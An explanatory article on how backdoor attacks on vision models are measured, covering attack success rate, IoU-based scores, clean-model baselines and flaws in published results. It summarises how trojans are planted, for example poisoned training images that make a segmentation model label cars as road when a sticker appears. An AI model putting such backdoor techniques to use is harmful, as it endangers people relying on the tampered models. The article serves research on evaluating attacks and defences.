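# Measuring backdoor attacks on vision models: attack success rate, output overlap (IoU) and their limits

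## What is a trojaned vision model, and what would count as hijacking it?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model returns an output the attacker chose. Researchers use "backdoored" and "trojaned" interchangeably to describe such a model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first attack of this kind to 2017, when Gu and colleagues published BadNets. They added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and gave those pictures a label they chose, and the classifier learned to attach that label to any picture with the patch.

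Most papers study attackers who tamper with training data. Attackers can also put malicious code in the training software or change the model's weights directly, according to *SoK*, a survey of backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025). How the backdoor was inserted hardly matters for measurement, because the scores depend on the finished model's outputs.

*Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack on Cityscapes, a collection of urban photographs in which every pixel belongs to one of 19 classes, including road, car and sidewalk. The trigger was a Hello Kitty picture 55 pixels square, which covers about 0.6% of a 512 by 1,024 image. The trojaned model labelled ordinary photographs normally. When Hello Kitty appeared on a wall or the road surface, even without touching a car, the model labelled the cars as road and still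 labelled most of the remaining scene correctly. A driving system that relied on these labels would not brake for the cars.

If every car disappears from the model's output, the attacker has clearly hijacked the model. It is less clear if half of one car remains, if the model labels the cars as buildings instead of road, or if the sidewalk changes too. It is also unclear what to conclude if an untampered model misses the same cars. Any score for a backdoor needs a rule for these cases, and different rules give different results.

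### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example produces a similar result without changing the model. The attacker takes a finished model and searches for a small change to an input that alters the prediction. A backdoor attacker usually acts twice, planting the behaviour during training and presenting the trigger at test time. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data.

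If a patch on an image causes strong misclassification, the cause could be a trojan or an adversarial example, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a US intelligence research programme that built thousands of trojaned models and set teams of researchers to detect them. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can also look trojaned. The programme's test team therefore trained its models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, but the detectors still raised false alarms, often over ordinary misclassification.

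The programme also found "natural" trojans in models that nobody had attacked. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that every trained network contains internal directions that can serve as backdoors. Their experiments cover two image-classifier architectures, which is weak support for a claim about every network, and their attack still edits the weights to amplify the direction it uses. But since models can have exploitable weaknesses without being attacked, a wrong output on a triggered image is not by itself evidence that anyone planted a trojan.

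### The outputs an attacker can alter

The simplest vision models return one label per image. The attacker wants a particular label, and each triggered image either gets it or does not.

Other models return more, and an attack on them can partly succeed. Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel. Object detectors return a set of boxes, each with a class. Reese and colleagues list four things a trigger can do: delete a box, add a false one, move one, or change its class. In one of their examples, a patch on a zebra makes the detector miss that zebra but still detect the rest of the herd.

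Tasks whose output has a value for every pixel are called dense prediction, and the standard cases are segmentation and depth estimation. Depth models estimate how far away each pixel of a scene is. *BadDepth* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor that removes the car ahead from the depth map and leaves the surrounding distances unchanged. Other models return a whole picture, such as a denoised or higher-resolution photograph. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that makes such models return an unrelated image, chosen in advance, whenever the trigger is present.

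### IoU, mIoU and Dice

The usual way to compare two regions of an image is intersection over union, or IoU. It is the area the regions share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result ranges from 0, when the regions do not overlap, to 1, when they are identical. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures for medical AI, lists Jaccard index and Tanimoto coefficient as other names for IoU.

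Suppose a car covers 100 pixels of the correct map. A model labels 80 pixels as car, and 60 of those lie on the real car. The two regions share 60 pixels and together cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120, so the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. The IoU is lower than both the share of the car the model found (60%) and the share of its car pixels that were correct (75%), because missed car pixels and pixels wrongly labeled as car both reduce it.

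The Dice coefficient, common in medical imaging, divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. For the same car it is 120/180, or 0.67. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on validating image analysis, gives the conversion Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). For any single pair of regions, each measure can therefore be calculated from the other, and Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. The conversion does not work for averages. Two images with IoUs of 0 and 1 have a mean IoU of 0.5 and a mean Dice of 0.5, but applying the formula to the mean IoU would give 0.67.

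Mean IoU, or mIoU, is an average of IoUs, normally taken over classes in segmentation. For example, *ConSeg* (2025), a paper on another segmentation backdoor, defines mIoU as the average overlap between predicted and true masks across all classes. Averaging over classes gives a class with few pixels the same weight as one that fills half the picture. Some papers average over images or video frames instead.

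In ordinary segmentation, IoU compares the model's prediction with the correct answer. In a backdoor attack, the output on a triggered image can be compared with the map the attacker wanted, the correct map, or the same model's output without the trigger. A high IoU can mean that the attack worked or that it failed, depending on the comparison, so a value of 0.9 can't be interpreted without knowing which two regions were compared.

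The word "perturbation" also has several meanings. NIST uses it for changes that an attacker makes to a test input. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, use it for changes to training images and their segmentation labels. It can also mean the change a trigger causes in a model's output, such as labelling a car as road. From here on, it mostly has this last meaning, and a perturbation-based IoU is any IoU computed from the model's output on a triggered image.

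### Four runs

An evaluator has two models to work with, a clean one and a trojaned one, and can feed each of them images with or without the trigger. That makes four runs. The clean model should match the trojaned one in architecture and training, apart from the tampering. Lan and colleagues give results for all four on Cityscapes, using a model whose makers had poisoned 20% of its training images:

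| | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | mIoU 73.56 | Car pixels turned to road: 0.13%; mIoU on other pixels: 71.43 |
| Trojaned model | mIoU 73.19 | Car pixels turned to road: 93.04%; mIoU on other pixels: 71.19 |

The share of car pixels turned to road is the attack success rate in this experiment.

In normal use, the backdoor lowers mIoU by 0.37 points (left-hand column). A buyer who tested the model on ordinary photographs would not notice a drop that small.

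The right-hand column compares the two models on the same images. The success rate is 0.13% for the clean model and 93.04% for the trojaned one, so the tampering accounts for nearly all of the effect. The clean model's low rate rules out the objection that a bright sticker might confuse any segmentation model.

The clean model's row shows what the trigger does without a backdoor. Running the trigger on a clean model is especially important when attackers optimise the trigger instead of using an ordinary image such as a Hello Kitty picture. Jiang and colleagues first searched for a faint pattern that pushed an image-restoration model's output towards their chosen picture, then trained the backdoor in with that pattern as the trigger. Such a trigger is already an adversarial perturbation, so some of its effect would presumably appear in a model with no backdoor. An evaluator who skips the clean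 run would credit the whole effect to the backdoor.

The trojaned model's row shows what its user would experience when the trigger comes into view. The mIoU falls from 73.19 without the trigger to 71.19 with it, but the second figure leaves out the car class. Lan and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference in classes. The clean model supports their explanation, since it shows a gap of 2.13 points without a backdoor. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that the trigger makes the model less accurate on the rest of the scene.

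The table does not show how often the trojaned model turns cars into road when no trigger is present, because Lan and colleagues define success only on triggered images. The mIoU puts a rough limit on how often this happens. If the whole loss of 0.37 points came from cars and no other class improved, the IoU for cars would have fallen by about 7 points (0.37 × 19 classes). A backdoor that fired constantly would have lowered the IoU for cars by more than that.

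### What people mean by a good backdoor

Papers praise backdoors as effective, stealthy or robust, and the words cover at least five separate properties:

- The result the attacker intended appears.
- Nothing else in the triggered output changes.
- Normal performance survives on images without the trigger.
- People and automatic checks have trouble noticing the trigger.
- The backdoor lasts when somebody retrains or edits the model.

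Authors group these properties differently. Jiang and colleagues ask for "effectiveness" and "normal-functionality". Zhang and colleagues sort their measures into effectiveness, utility and stealthiness. Their utility category covers performance on clean images and on the undisturbed parts of triggered ones. The grouping matters because the properties do not always rise and fall together in practice.

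Guo and colleagues show that a BadNets-style attack on a depth model yields the same fixed depth map for every triggered image. The attacker gets the intended map each time, but it contains none of the scene's real features. Guo and colleagues consider such an attack unrealistic and easy to detect on an actual road.

Whether a backdoor appears to preserve normal performance can depend on the metric. Guo and colleagues compared their trojaned depth models with clean ones on ordinary images and concluded that the backdoor left normal function intact. The share of pixels with a small relative error supports this conclusion, since it fell by one percentage point or less in all four models they tested. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose by between 37% and 60% in the same models. I would not call that intact, because even an occasional large depth error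 can matter when a vehicle relies on the model to brake.

Attacks with similar success rates can differ in how well they survive retraining. Lan and colleagues compared their basic attack, which had a success rate of 93.04%, with a variant that reached 95.46%. After they briefly retrained both models on a tenth of the clean training images, the basic attack's success rate fell to 7.70% and the variant's only to 55.08%, widening the gap from about 2 points to 47.

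Making an attack stealthier can also make it less effective. When Zhang and colleagues halved the intensity of the trigger in their car-to-road attack on the BDD100K set of driving images, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 89.4%. An attacker might accept that drop in exchange for stealth, but a ranking by success rate alone would place the stealthier version lower.

### Why defenders need good scores

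A flawed metric often does the most harm to people developing defences. A defence is judged by how much it lowers some metric, so that judgement is only as reliable as the metric and the attack used to test it.

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and warn of a "false sense of security". The newest of the five attacks those papers used most often dates from 2021. Only about 58% of the defences were tested against an attacker who knew of the defence and adapted to it, and only nine papers reported how stealthy the attack was. Fewer than half of all the papers reported clean accuracy, so readers often cannot tell whether a defence removed the backdoor or damaged the model.

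Even in careful work, a defence can look effective because the attack was already weak. Zhang and colleagues tested ABL, a method that tries to identify poisoned training samples by their training loss and then retrains without them. They report that ABL reduced the success rate of HBA, an early segmentation attack whose trigger is a black line, to 15.9%, and they describe the attack as mitigated. But HBA's success rate was only 18.2% before any defence, so ABL lowered it by about two percentage points. ABL lowered the success rate of their own car-to-road attack by nearly 17 points, from 94.3% to 77.5%, but the model still erased most of the cars.

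Detectors try to tell trojaned models from clean ones, and testing them depends on first scoring whether each attack worked. Reese and colleagues describe a programme that trained 19,264 models for its tests, roughly half of them trojaned. If some of the supposedly trojaned models barely respond to their triggers, or some of the clean ones respond to a patch, a detector can be marked wrong for a correct judgement.

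## What does attack success rate measure, and what does it leave out?

An image classifier returns one label per picture, so scoring an attack on it is simple. The evaluator adds the trigger to a set of test images and counts how many get the attacker's label. Let f be the model, T the operation that adds the trigger, t the target label and D the set of test images whose true class is not t. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, define the attack success rate, or ASR, as:

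ASR = |{x ∈ D : f(T(x)) = t}| / |D|

D leaves out images of the target class because the attacker's label is the correct answer for them. If the target is "truck", any good classifier will label a triggered photograph of a truck correctly. If D included trucks and had ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%.

Some papers also count images that already belong to the target class. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) do so in *DeBackdoor* to keep the denominator the same for every target class, and they note that the difference is small when ASR is near 100%. The difference grows as attacks get weaker. With ten equally sized classes, if the target-class images all keep their label, an attack that works on 99% of the other images scores 99.1%, while one that works on 50% scores 55%.

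Other attacks apply to a single source class, so D contains only that class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack called FLIP on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one version, the attacker wants dogs labelled as cats. The 94.7% success rate was measured on the 1,000 test images of dogs, so it doesn't measure what the trigger does to images of other classes, such as frogs.

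ASR alone can't identify a good backdoor. A broken model that labels every picture "truck" has an ASR of 100% if "truck" is the attacker's target. Papers therefore also report accuracy on clean images, which would be low for such a model. Clean accuracy alone is also inadequate, because a backdoor can leave it almost unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors in several simple classifiers, with success rates between 96.67% and 100%. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the largest loss on a similar set of clothing pictures was 3.3 points.

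Researchers have measured both attack success and ordinary accuracy since the earliest work on backdoors. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if it is accurate enough on images the customer has held back. The attacker has to pass that check and also make the model's predictions on triggered inputs differ from those of an honestly trained model. A few months later, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) defined attack success rate and standard test accuracy much as researchers use them now. Its rule for success was stricter than usual, counting a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, because face-recognition systems often reject uncertain matches.

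The attacker's goal in BadNets involves both a tampered model and an honest one, but the formula for attack success rate (ASR) includes only the tampered model. Most of the score's problems come from leaving out the honest model.

### What a clean model scores

A model without a backdoor will sometimes give a triggered image the target label, partly because it confuses similar classes. Dey and Islam measured how often this happens by training models on correct labels and testing them on triggered images. They call this rate the "clean-label floor". It was 0.1% for trucks labelled as deer and 6.1% for dogs labelled as cats.

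The floor matters most when judging a defence. Dey and Islam deleted suspicious training examples and retrained the model, which cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks and from 94.7% to 24.3% for dogs. The truck rate is back at its floor, so the attack has no measurable effect left. For dogs, about 18 of the remaining 24 points are above the floor.

A trigger can also cover the part of the image the model needs. Popovic and colleagues studied digit classifiers using trigger patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels on 28 by 28 pixel images. A patch that size can overwrite the digit, and with large enough patches even clean models approached an ASR of 100%. The digit 8 was an especially easy target because it is easy to make other digits resemble it.

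The objection also applies to text classifiers. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argued that ASR may overestimate the strength of backdoor attacks on them, because a model can misclassify a triggered input for reasons other than the backdoor.

One correction is to count only the images whose label changes. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a backdoor whose trigger is quantisation, a routine step that compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. The images do not change. An image counts as a success if its true class is not the target and the poisoned model gives it the target label only after compression. In one CIFAR-10 test, a different compression method failed to set off the backdoor. The model still gave the target label to 10.09% of the images, presumably because about a tenth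 of them belonged to the target class. The corrected ASR was 0.09%.

Wang and colleagues' reported scores do not match their printed formula. The formula divides by the whole test set, which would cap the score at about 90% with ten equal classes, yet they report more than 99% on MNIST. The scores also closely follow the models' ordinary accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, three of the compressed models gave the target label to every test image. Their corrected success rates were 68.67%, 75.48% and 77.64%, each within 0.1 percentage points of the same model's accuracy before compression. It looks as if only images that the model had first labelled correctly could count as successes. A score calculated this way would be higher for a more accurate model even if the attack worked equally well on all of them, which would weaken the evidence for Wang and colleagues' suggestion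 that stronger models may be more vulnerable.

We can apply the same rule to an ordinary trigger by comparing the trojaned model's output with and without the trigger. But this only removes images that the model already misclassified as the attacker's target. If a large patch makes a 3 look like an 8, the label changes in a clean model too, and the rule counts a success even though that model has no backdoor.

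Running a clean model on the same triggered images deals with that problem. Eggen and colleagues, whose attack edits a trained classifier's weights, did this for 16 combinations of model, dataset and class pair. They also optimised the trigger, so some effect on the clean model was to be expected. It was large. In nine of the 16 cases the clean model gave the attacker's label to more than half of the triggered images. Four of the cases show how far the corrected and uncorrected scores can diverge:

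| Model and class pair | ASR, clean model | ASR, trojaned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% | 4 |
| Vision transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 4 |
| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 60 |
| Vision transformer, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 89 |

The attack on fat tissue has the highest attack success rate of the 16 attacks, but editing the model's weights added almost nothing to it. The edit accounts for the whole effect of the blood-cell attack, which has one of the lowest rates. For cars and trucks, the confidence intervals for the success rates with and without the edit overlap, so the experiment does not establish that the edit helped.

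The rules can be compared on an example test set of 1,000 images, with 100 from each of ten classes and "truck" as the target class. With the trigger present, the trojaned model labels 98 of the 100 real trucks and 812 of the other 900 images as trucks. Without the trigger, it labels 27 of those 900 images as trucks, and 25 of the 27 keep that label when the trigger is added. A clean model labels 270 of the 900 triggered images as trucks.

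| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count every image labelled "truck" | 910 / 1,000 | 91.0% |
| Exclude real trucks | 812 / 900 | 90.2% |
| Also exclude images labelled "truck" without the trigger | 787 / 873 | 90.1% |
| Exclude real trucks and subtract the clean model's rate | (812 − 270) / 900 | 60.2 points |

Only the clean model's result shows that the trigger causes much of the effect even without a backdoor. The first three results are nearly the same, and from them alone a reader could easily conclude that corrections make no difference.

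Even the subtraction is slightly imprecise, because the two models may fail on different images. If the clean model's 270 images are all among the trojaned model's 812, the tampering turned 542 failures into successes. If the two sets share only 182 images, the smallest overlap possible, it turned 630 failures into successes (70% of the total) and 88 successes into failures. An evaluator who records the result for each image can count both kinds of change exactly.

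### The same model with a different trigger

The formula also contains T, the trigger used in the test, so a trojaned model has a separate ASR for each trigger tested on it.

*Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varies trigger strength separately in training and testing. One of its CIFAR-10 models learned its backdoor from a fully opaque square patch. The ASR was 99.98% with that patch in the test images, 84.39% when the patch was at 60% opacity, 46.49% at 50%, and 9.90% at 20%. A paper that tested only the opaque patch would correctly report 99.98%, but a reader could think that number described the model in general.

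An average ASR can also hide opacities at which an attack hardly works. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues measured ASR over a range of test opacities. When all the training triggers had the same opacity, the average ASR was 84.67% but the worst was 10.61%. When the training opacities were mixed, the average was 99.08% and the worst was as high as 92.77%. The worst ASR means little unless the paper states the range of opacities, since any attack fails if the patch is faint enough.

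When a trigger fails, its success rate probably reflects how often the model gives the target label anyway, which depends on the dataset and the target class. Lin and colleagues describe a success rate of about 10% as a random guess, which fits CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, but not their other datasets. Triggers that failed completely scored around 0.1% on a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign, where guessing would give 2.3%, and 28% to 30% on a set of faces in eight classes, where guessing would give 12.5%. A success rate of 30% could therefore mean a partly working backdoor on CIFAR-10 but no backdoor on the faces.

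Real triggers rarely match the training trigger exactly, because lighting, distance and image compression change how a sticker looks in an image. When Lin and colleagues photographed real stickers and tinted plastic sheets, attacks succeeded less often than with triggers added by software. Attacks tended to fail when the trigger was weaker than the one used in training, but could still work when it was stronger.

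ASR can depend on the position and number of trigger patches as well as on the trigger's strength. Dey and Islam tried to reproduce a FLIP attack with a published ASR of 99.9% and got 32.4%, although clean accuracy was almost the same (89.94% against 89.91%). They had put a patch in one corner of each test image, whereas the published result used all four corners, so the two ASRs come from different tests and neither disproves the other. It is not certain that the missing patches caused the gap, because this was a single run and other differences may have contributed.

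### Near misses and the continuous version

ASR counts each image as either a success or a failure. An image where the model gives the target label a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one where it gives 0.99. If there are only two possible labels, an image at 0.49 counts as a failure.

This is a particular problem for a defender who has to search for an unknown trigger. The defender usually tries a candidate, changes it slightly and keeps the change if the score improves. A small improvement rarely flips the label of any image, so ASR stays the same and the defender can't tell which changes to keep.

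Popovic and colleagues replaced it with a continuous version, cASR. For each triggered image they take the probability of the target label and subtract the highest probability of any other label. The margin, δ, is positive if the attack succeeds and negative if it fails. An S-shaped curve turns it into a value between 0 and 1, and cASR is the average over b test images:

cASR = (1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

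The constant λ sets how steep the curve is. As λ goes to infinity, each image contributes 1 or 0 and cASR becomes ordinary ASR. At λ = 0, every image contributes 0.5, whatever the model does. Suppose λ = 10 and two triggers both fail on an image, one with a margin of −0.1 and the other with −0.9. Both have an ASR of 0, but the first contributes 0.27 to cASR and the second about 0.0001, so the search can use cASR to identify the more promising trigger.

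Popovic and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9998 between cASR and ASR when λ is well chosen, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Replacing ASR with cASR in a results table would therefore change very little. The advantage of cASR is in the search, and detection got markedly worse when they raised λ, which brought the curve closer to a plain yes or no.

The continuous score (cASR) still needs a baseline. When Popovic and colleagues searched clean models for triggers that work by slightly warping the image, the best they found averaged a cASR of 28.8% on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on MNIST. In models with a planted warping backdoor that sends every class to one target, the averages were 99.9% on both. Their detector flags models that score above 95%, which easily separates these two groups, but a score of 60% would be harder to interpret.

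A high ASR also doesn't show how a trigger works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) used standard adversarial attacks to push trojaned models towards the attacker's label, often with high success, but such inputs need not use the planted backdoor. Popovic and colleagues count any trigger with a high ASR as a backdoor vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental, which is sensible for a developer deciding whether to install a model. But a low ASR does not prove that a model is harmless. Riaz and Yu found that backdoors with deliberately low success rates could evade existing detectors and still be useful to an attacker.

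ASR also hides how success varies between classes. Suppose an attack covers nine equally common classes of traffic sign and has an ASR of 88.9%. It might work on most signs in every class, or on every sign in eight classes and never on stop signs, which could be the only class the attacker cares about. Success rates for each class would distinguish the two cases.

ASR also counts all failures the same way. If the attacker wants stop signs read as speed limits and the model reads one as a yield sign, ASR counts the attack as a failure, even though the car may still not stop. Gu and colleagues also considered attacks that aim for any wrong label, and they measured one of them by the drop in accuracy instead. When they retrained a backdoored model for US traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones, the trigger still made it 25% less accurate on average.

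The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) extends ASR to models that return more than a label, using the share of triggered inputs on which the misbehaviour the attacker wants occurs, such as a missed object or a wrong mask. Evaluators must then decide how much of a mask has to be wrong for the attack to count as a success, unless they score each pixel separately as a success or failure.

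## How is success rate counted when every pixel gets a label?

A segmentation model gives a 512 by 1,024 photograph more than half a million labels, and an attack can change some of them and miss others. Most papers on these attacks therefore count pixels instead of images. Lan and colleagues, whose trojaned model turns cars into road when Hello Kitty appears, define the attack success rate as:

ASR = N_success / N_victim

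N_victim is the number of victim pixels, meaning all pixels of the class under attack (here, cars) in test images with the trigger. N_success is the number of victim pixels that the model assigns to the target class (here, road). A car pixel that the model labels as building counts as a failure, as does one it still labels as car.

Lan and colleagues add two scores for the rest of the model's behaviour. Both are called "accuracy" but measure overlap. Poisoned benign accuracy (PBA) is the mIoU on triggered images, excluding the victim pixels. Clean benign accuracy (CBA) is the mIoU across all classes on images without the trigger.

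### What each score misses

Consider a street image of 1,000 pixels, of which 400 are road, 300 building, 200 car and 100 sidewalk. If the trigger makes the model label the entire image as road, ASR is 100%, because every car pixel became road. The damage to the other 800 pixels shows up in PBA, which is only 16.7%, the average of an IoU of 400/800 for road and 0 for both building and sidewalk. CBA could still be normal, because its test images contain no trigger.

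PBA and CBA can be high even when an attack fails. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model label trains as road, the ASR was 1.43%, but PBA was 65.30, the highest for any of the eight object classes they attacked in this way, and CBA was 61.85. They attribute the failure to the small number of trains in the data, which probably also explains the high PBA. Removing a class with an IoU of 0 from a 19-class average of 61.85 would raise the average to 65.29, almost the same as the PBA, so the model probably could not recognise trains even without a trigger.

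CBA is especially useful for judging a defence. Lan and colleagues tried to remove their backdoor by deleting 30 of the 256 channels in the model's last convolutional layer. This harmed ordinary segmentation more than the backdoor, with CBA falling by about 15 points, to 57.75, and ASR by about 9, to 84.26%.

PBA and CBA average over different classes, so the difference between them is hard to interpret. The missing car class, which Lan and colleagues give as the cause, can explain only part of their 2.00-point gap. Even if the IoU for cars were 100, dropping it from a 19-class average of 73.19 would lower the average by only 1.49 points. The trigger may account for the rest, since it hides part of the scene.

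Some of the figures are also doubtful. These results come from DeepLabV3, one of three architectures that Lan and colleagues tested. In their main Cityscapes results for DeepLabV3, the gap is exactly 2.00 points in all 21 models trojaned with the basic attack and its two main variants, which is very unlikely if they measured the two scores separately. The gap varies in the other two architectures. DeepLabV3's 21 PBA values on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, are also identical to its CBA values on Cityscapes. Some ASR results have a similar problem. In the Cityscapes models with 1% of the training images poisoned, moving the trigger away from the cars changed all three architectures' success rates in almost exactly the same proportions.

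Independent results support the basic finding that the attack works. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented it on other driving images and measured an ASR of 83.14%. *ConSeg* reports 93.83% to 100% on Cityscapes, with riders as the victims instead of cars. But Lan and colleagues' PBA figures for DeepLabV3 are weak evidence that the attack leaves the labels in the rest of the scene intact.

### One name for several quantities

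Some papers define ASR differently. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, attacked models that label aerial and satellite images. Their attack is meant to change every pixel's label, turning each class into the next one on a list. But they count any wrong label as a success, so their ASR is the share of pixels that the model gets wrong on triggered images. PBA doesn't apply to this attack because every pixel is a victim.

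A model without a backdoor also gets some pixels wrong, and Dräger and colleagues do not report how many, so their low ASRs are hard to interpret. A BadNets-style attack on PSPNet, a widely used segmentation model, had an ASR of 15.90% on images of the German town of Vaihingen. On clean images, the backdoored model had a mean F1 score (the Dice coefficient averaged over classes) of 82.86, against 83.06 for the clean model. With that much ordinary error, the backdoor may have had almost no effect.

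Higher scores can also mislead. An attack called WaNet had an ASR of 58.18% on another model, LinkNet, but cut the mean F1 on clean images from 82.24 to 33.16, so that model segments badly with or without the trigger. Dräger and colleagues' own attack is more convincing because one version had an ASR of 86.01% on LinkNet and left the mean F1 on clean images at 80.78.

*Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) defines ASR differently for two kinds of attack on overhead images. In one, a black line or square makes the model label foliage as building, and ASR is the share of foliage pixels whose label changes. In the other, the attacker pastes a picture of foliage into the image to get the model to label it as building, and ASR is measured only on the pixels the picture covers.

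For the model trained on ordinary colour images, the success rates were 92.4% for the line, 93.1% for the square and 90.5% for the pasted foliage. The scores are similar, but the line and square erase nearly all the foliage in a scene, while the pasted foliage affects only the area it covers.

Zhang and colleagues also vary the denominator depending on the attacker's goal. They count only the region where a false object should appear if the attacker wants to add one, and only the pixels of the targeted car if the attacker targets a single car. Otherwise they use every pixel of the victim class, as Lan and colleagues do.

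The earlier street image shows how much the success rate depends on its definition. Suppose its 200 car pixels now belong to two cars, a near one with 160 pixels and a far one with 40. With the trigger present, the model labels the near car as 140 pixels of road, 10 of building and 10 of car. It labels the far car as 10 pixels of road, 10 of building and 20 of car. It also mislabels 40 of the other 800 pixels. The trigger covers 20 building pixels, and the model labels 18 of them as road.

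| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Car pixels that became road | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| Wrong pixels anywhere in the image | 210 / 1,000 | 21% |
| Pixels of the near car that became road | 140 / 160 | 87.5% |
| Pixels of the far car that became road | 10 / 40 | 25% |
| Pixels under the trigger that became road | 18 / 20 | 90% |

The ASR for the same output therefore ranges from 21% to 90%. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether most of the scene or only a small patch is wrong.

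Even results that use the same definition aren't always comparable. Three groups reimplemented the black-line trigger from a 2021 paper and measured the share of victim pixels that their models labeled as the target class. Zhang and colleagues got 18.2%, Lan and colleagues 35.4%, and Bishoff and colleagues more than 92%. They used different images, models and victim classes, so the spread is weak evidence of how strong the original attack was.

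The source of the correct labels can differ as well. In one experiment, Lan and colleagues printed Hello Kitty on a sheet 84 centimetres wide, placed it in real streets and took 265 frames from their videos. They used a clean model's output as the correct labels instead of labelling the frames by hand. The ASR of 60.23% is therefore the share of the clean model's car pixels that the trojaned model labelled as road. PBA and CBA were both close to 90, compared with a little over 70 on Cityscapes. Lan and colleagues suggest that filming conditions caused the difference, but a simpler explanation is that the outputs of two similar models match each other more closely than either matches human labels.

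### Attacks on whole classes and single cars

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, training about 500 models. Most of their experiments used BDD100K, which has the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. They picked pairs of classes that segmentation models represent similarly, because these are easier to swap. The table gives their results for two architectures, ConvNeXt-T and PSPNet, whose clean models had an mIoU of 63.21 and 58.88 respectively.

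| Attack | ConvNeXt-T: ASR | PBA | CBA | PSPNet: ASR | PBA | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 93.52% | 60.90 | 62.65 | 90.88% | 48.14 | 50.53 |
| Car to road | 94.28% | 62.83 | 63.10 | 93.30% | 57.03 | 57.84 |
| Road to car | 98.35% | 61.59 | 62.60 | 97.81% | 47.79 | 49.76 |
| Sidewalk to road | 93.15% | 62.81 | 62.82 | 93.16% | 50.33 | 49.09 |

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the attacks largely preserve the models' usefulness holds for ConvNeXt-T but not for PSPNet. ConvNeXt-T's CBA stays within 0.7 points of the clean model's, while PSPNet's falls by 8 to 10 points in three of the four attacks. A buyer who knew how well a clean PSPNet performs would probably notice that drop.

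PBA and CBA are close in every row, so comparing them with each other would not reveal the damage. CBA needs to be compared with a clean model's ordinary mIoU, and PBA with a clean model's mIoU on the same triggered images, ignoring the same victim pixels. Lan and colleagues report the latter figure, but Zhang and colleagues do not.

Zhang and colleagues also do not report an ASR for clean models. This matters more here than for Lan and colleagues' cars, because a model is likely to confuse classes that look similar to it even without a backdoor. A clean model presumably labels some sidewalk as road, and the 93% for that attack includes those pixels.

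A CBA well above the clean model's score also needs an explanation. Bishoff and colleagues' clean colour-image model had an mIoU of 76.1 on ordinary images, but the same kind of model trojaned with the line trigger scored 84.1. When they trained five clean models, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so chance is an unlikely cause. Wrong training labels should not improve a model by 8 points, which suggests that the two tests differed.

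In their instance-level attacks, Zhang and colleagues put the trigger on particular cars and wanted the model to mislabel only those. They varied the number of cars they targeted in an image:

| Attack | Cars targeted | ASR | PBA | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 1 | 89.34% | 62.34 | 64.12 |
| Car to person | 3 | 91.56% | 59.67 | 60.89 |
| Car to person | All | 93.52% | 60.90 | 62.65 |
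| Car to road | 1 | 90.76% | 64.21 | 64.56 |
| Car to road | 3 | 92.45% | 61.56 | 60.89 |
| Car to road | All | 94.28% | 62.83 | 63.10 |

The attack works almost as well on one car as on all of them. But ASR can't show that the attack was selective, because ASR excludes the cars without a trigger. A cruder backdoor that erased every car in the image could have the same ASR.

PBA, as Zhang and colleagues define it, should cover the untargeted cars, but cars are only one of the 19 classes it averages. If the IoU for untargeted cars fell from 90 to 0, PBA would drop by about 4.7 points, and if it fell to 45, PBA would drop by about 2.4. CBA already varies by 3.67 points among the models in the table, so a moderate effect on untargeted cars could easily go unnoticed. The share of pixels on untargeted cars that the model assigns to the target class would measure this effect directly.

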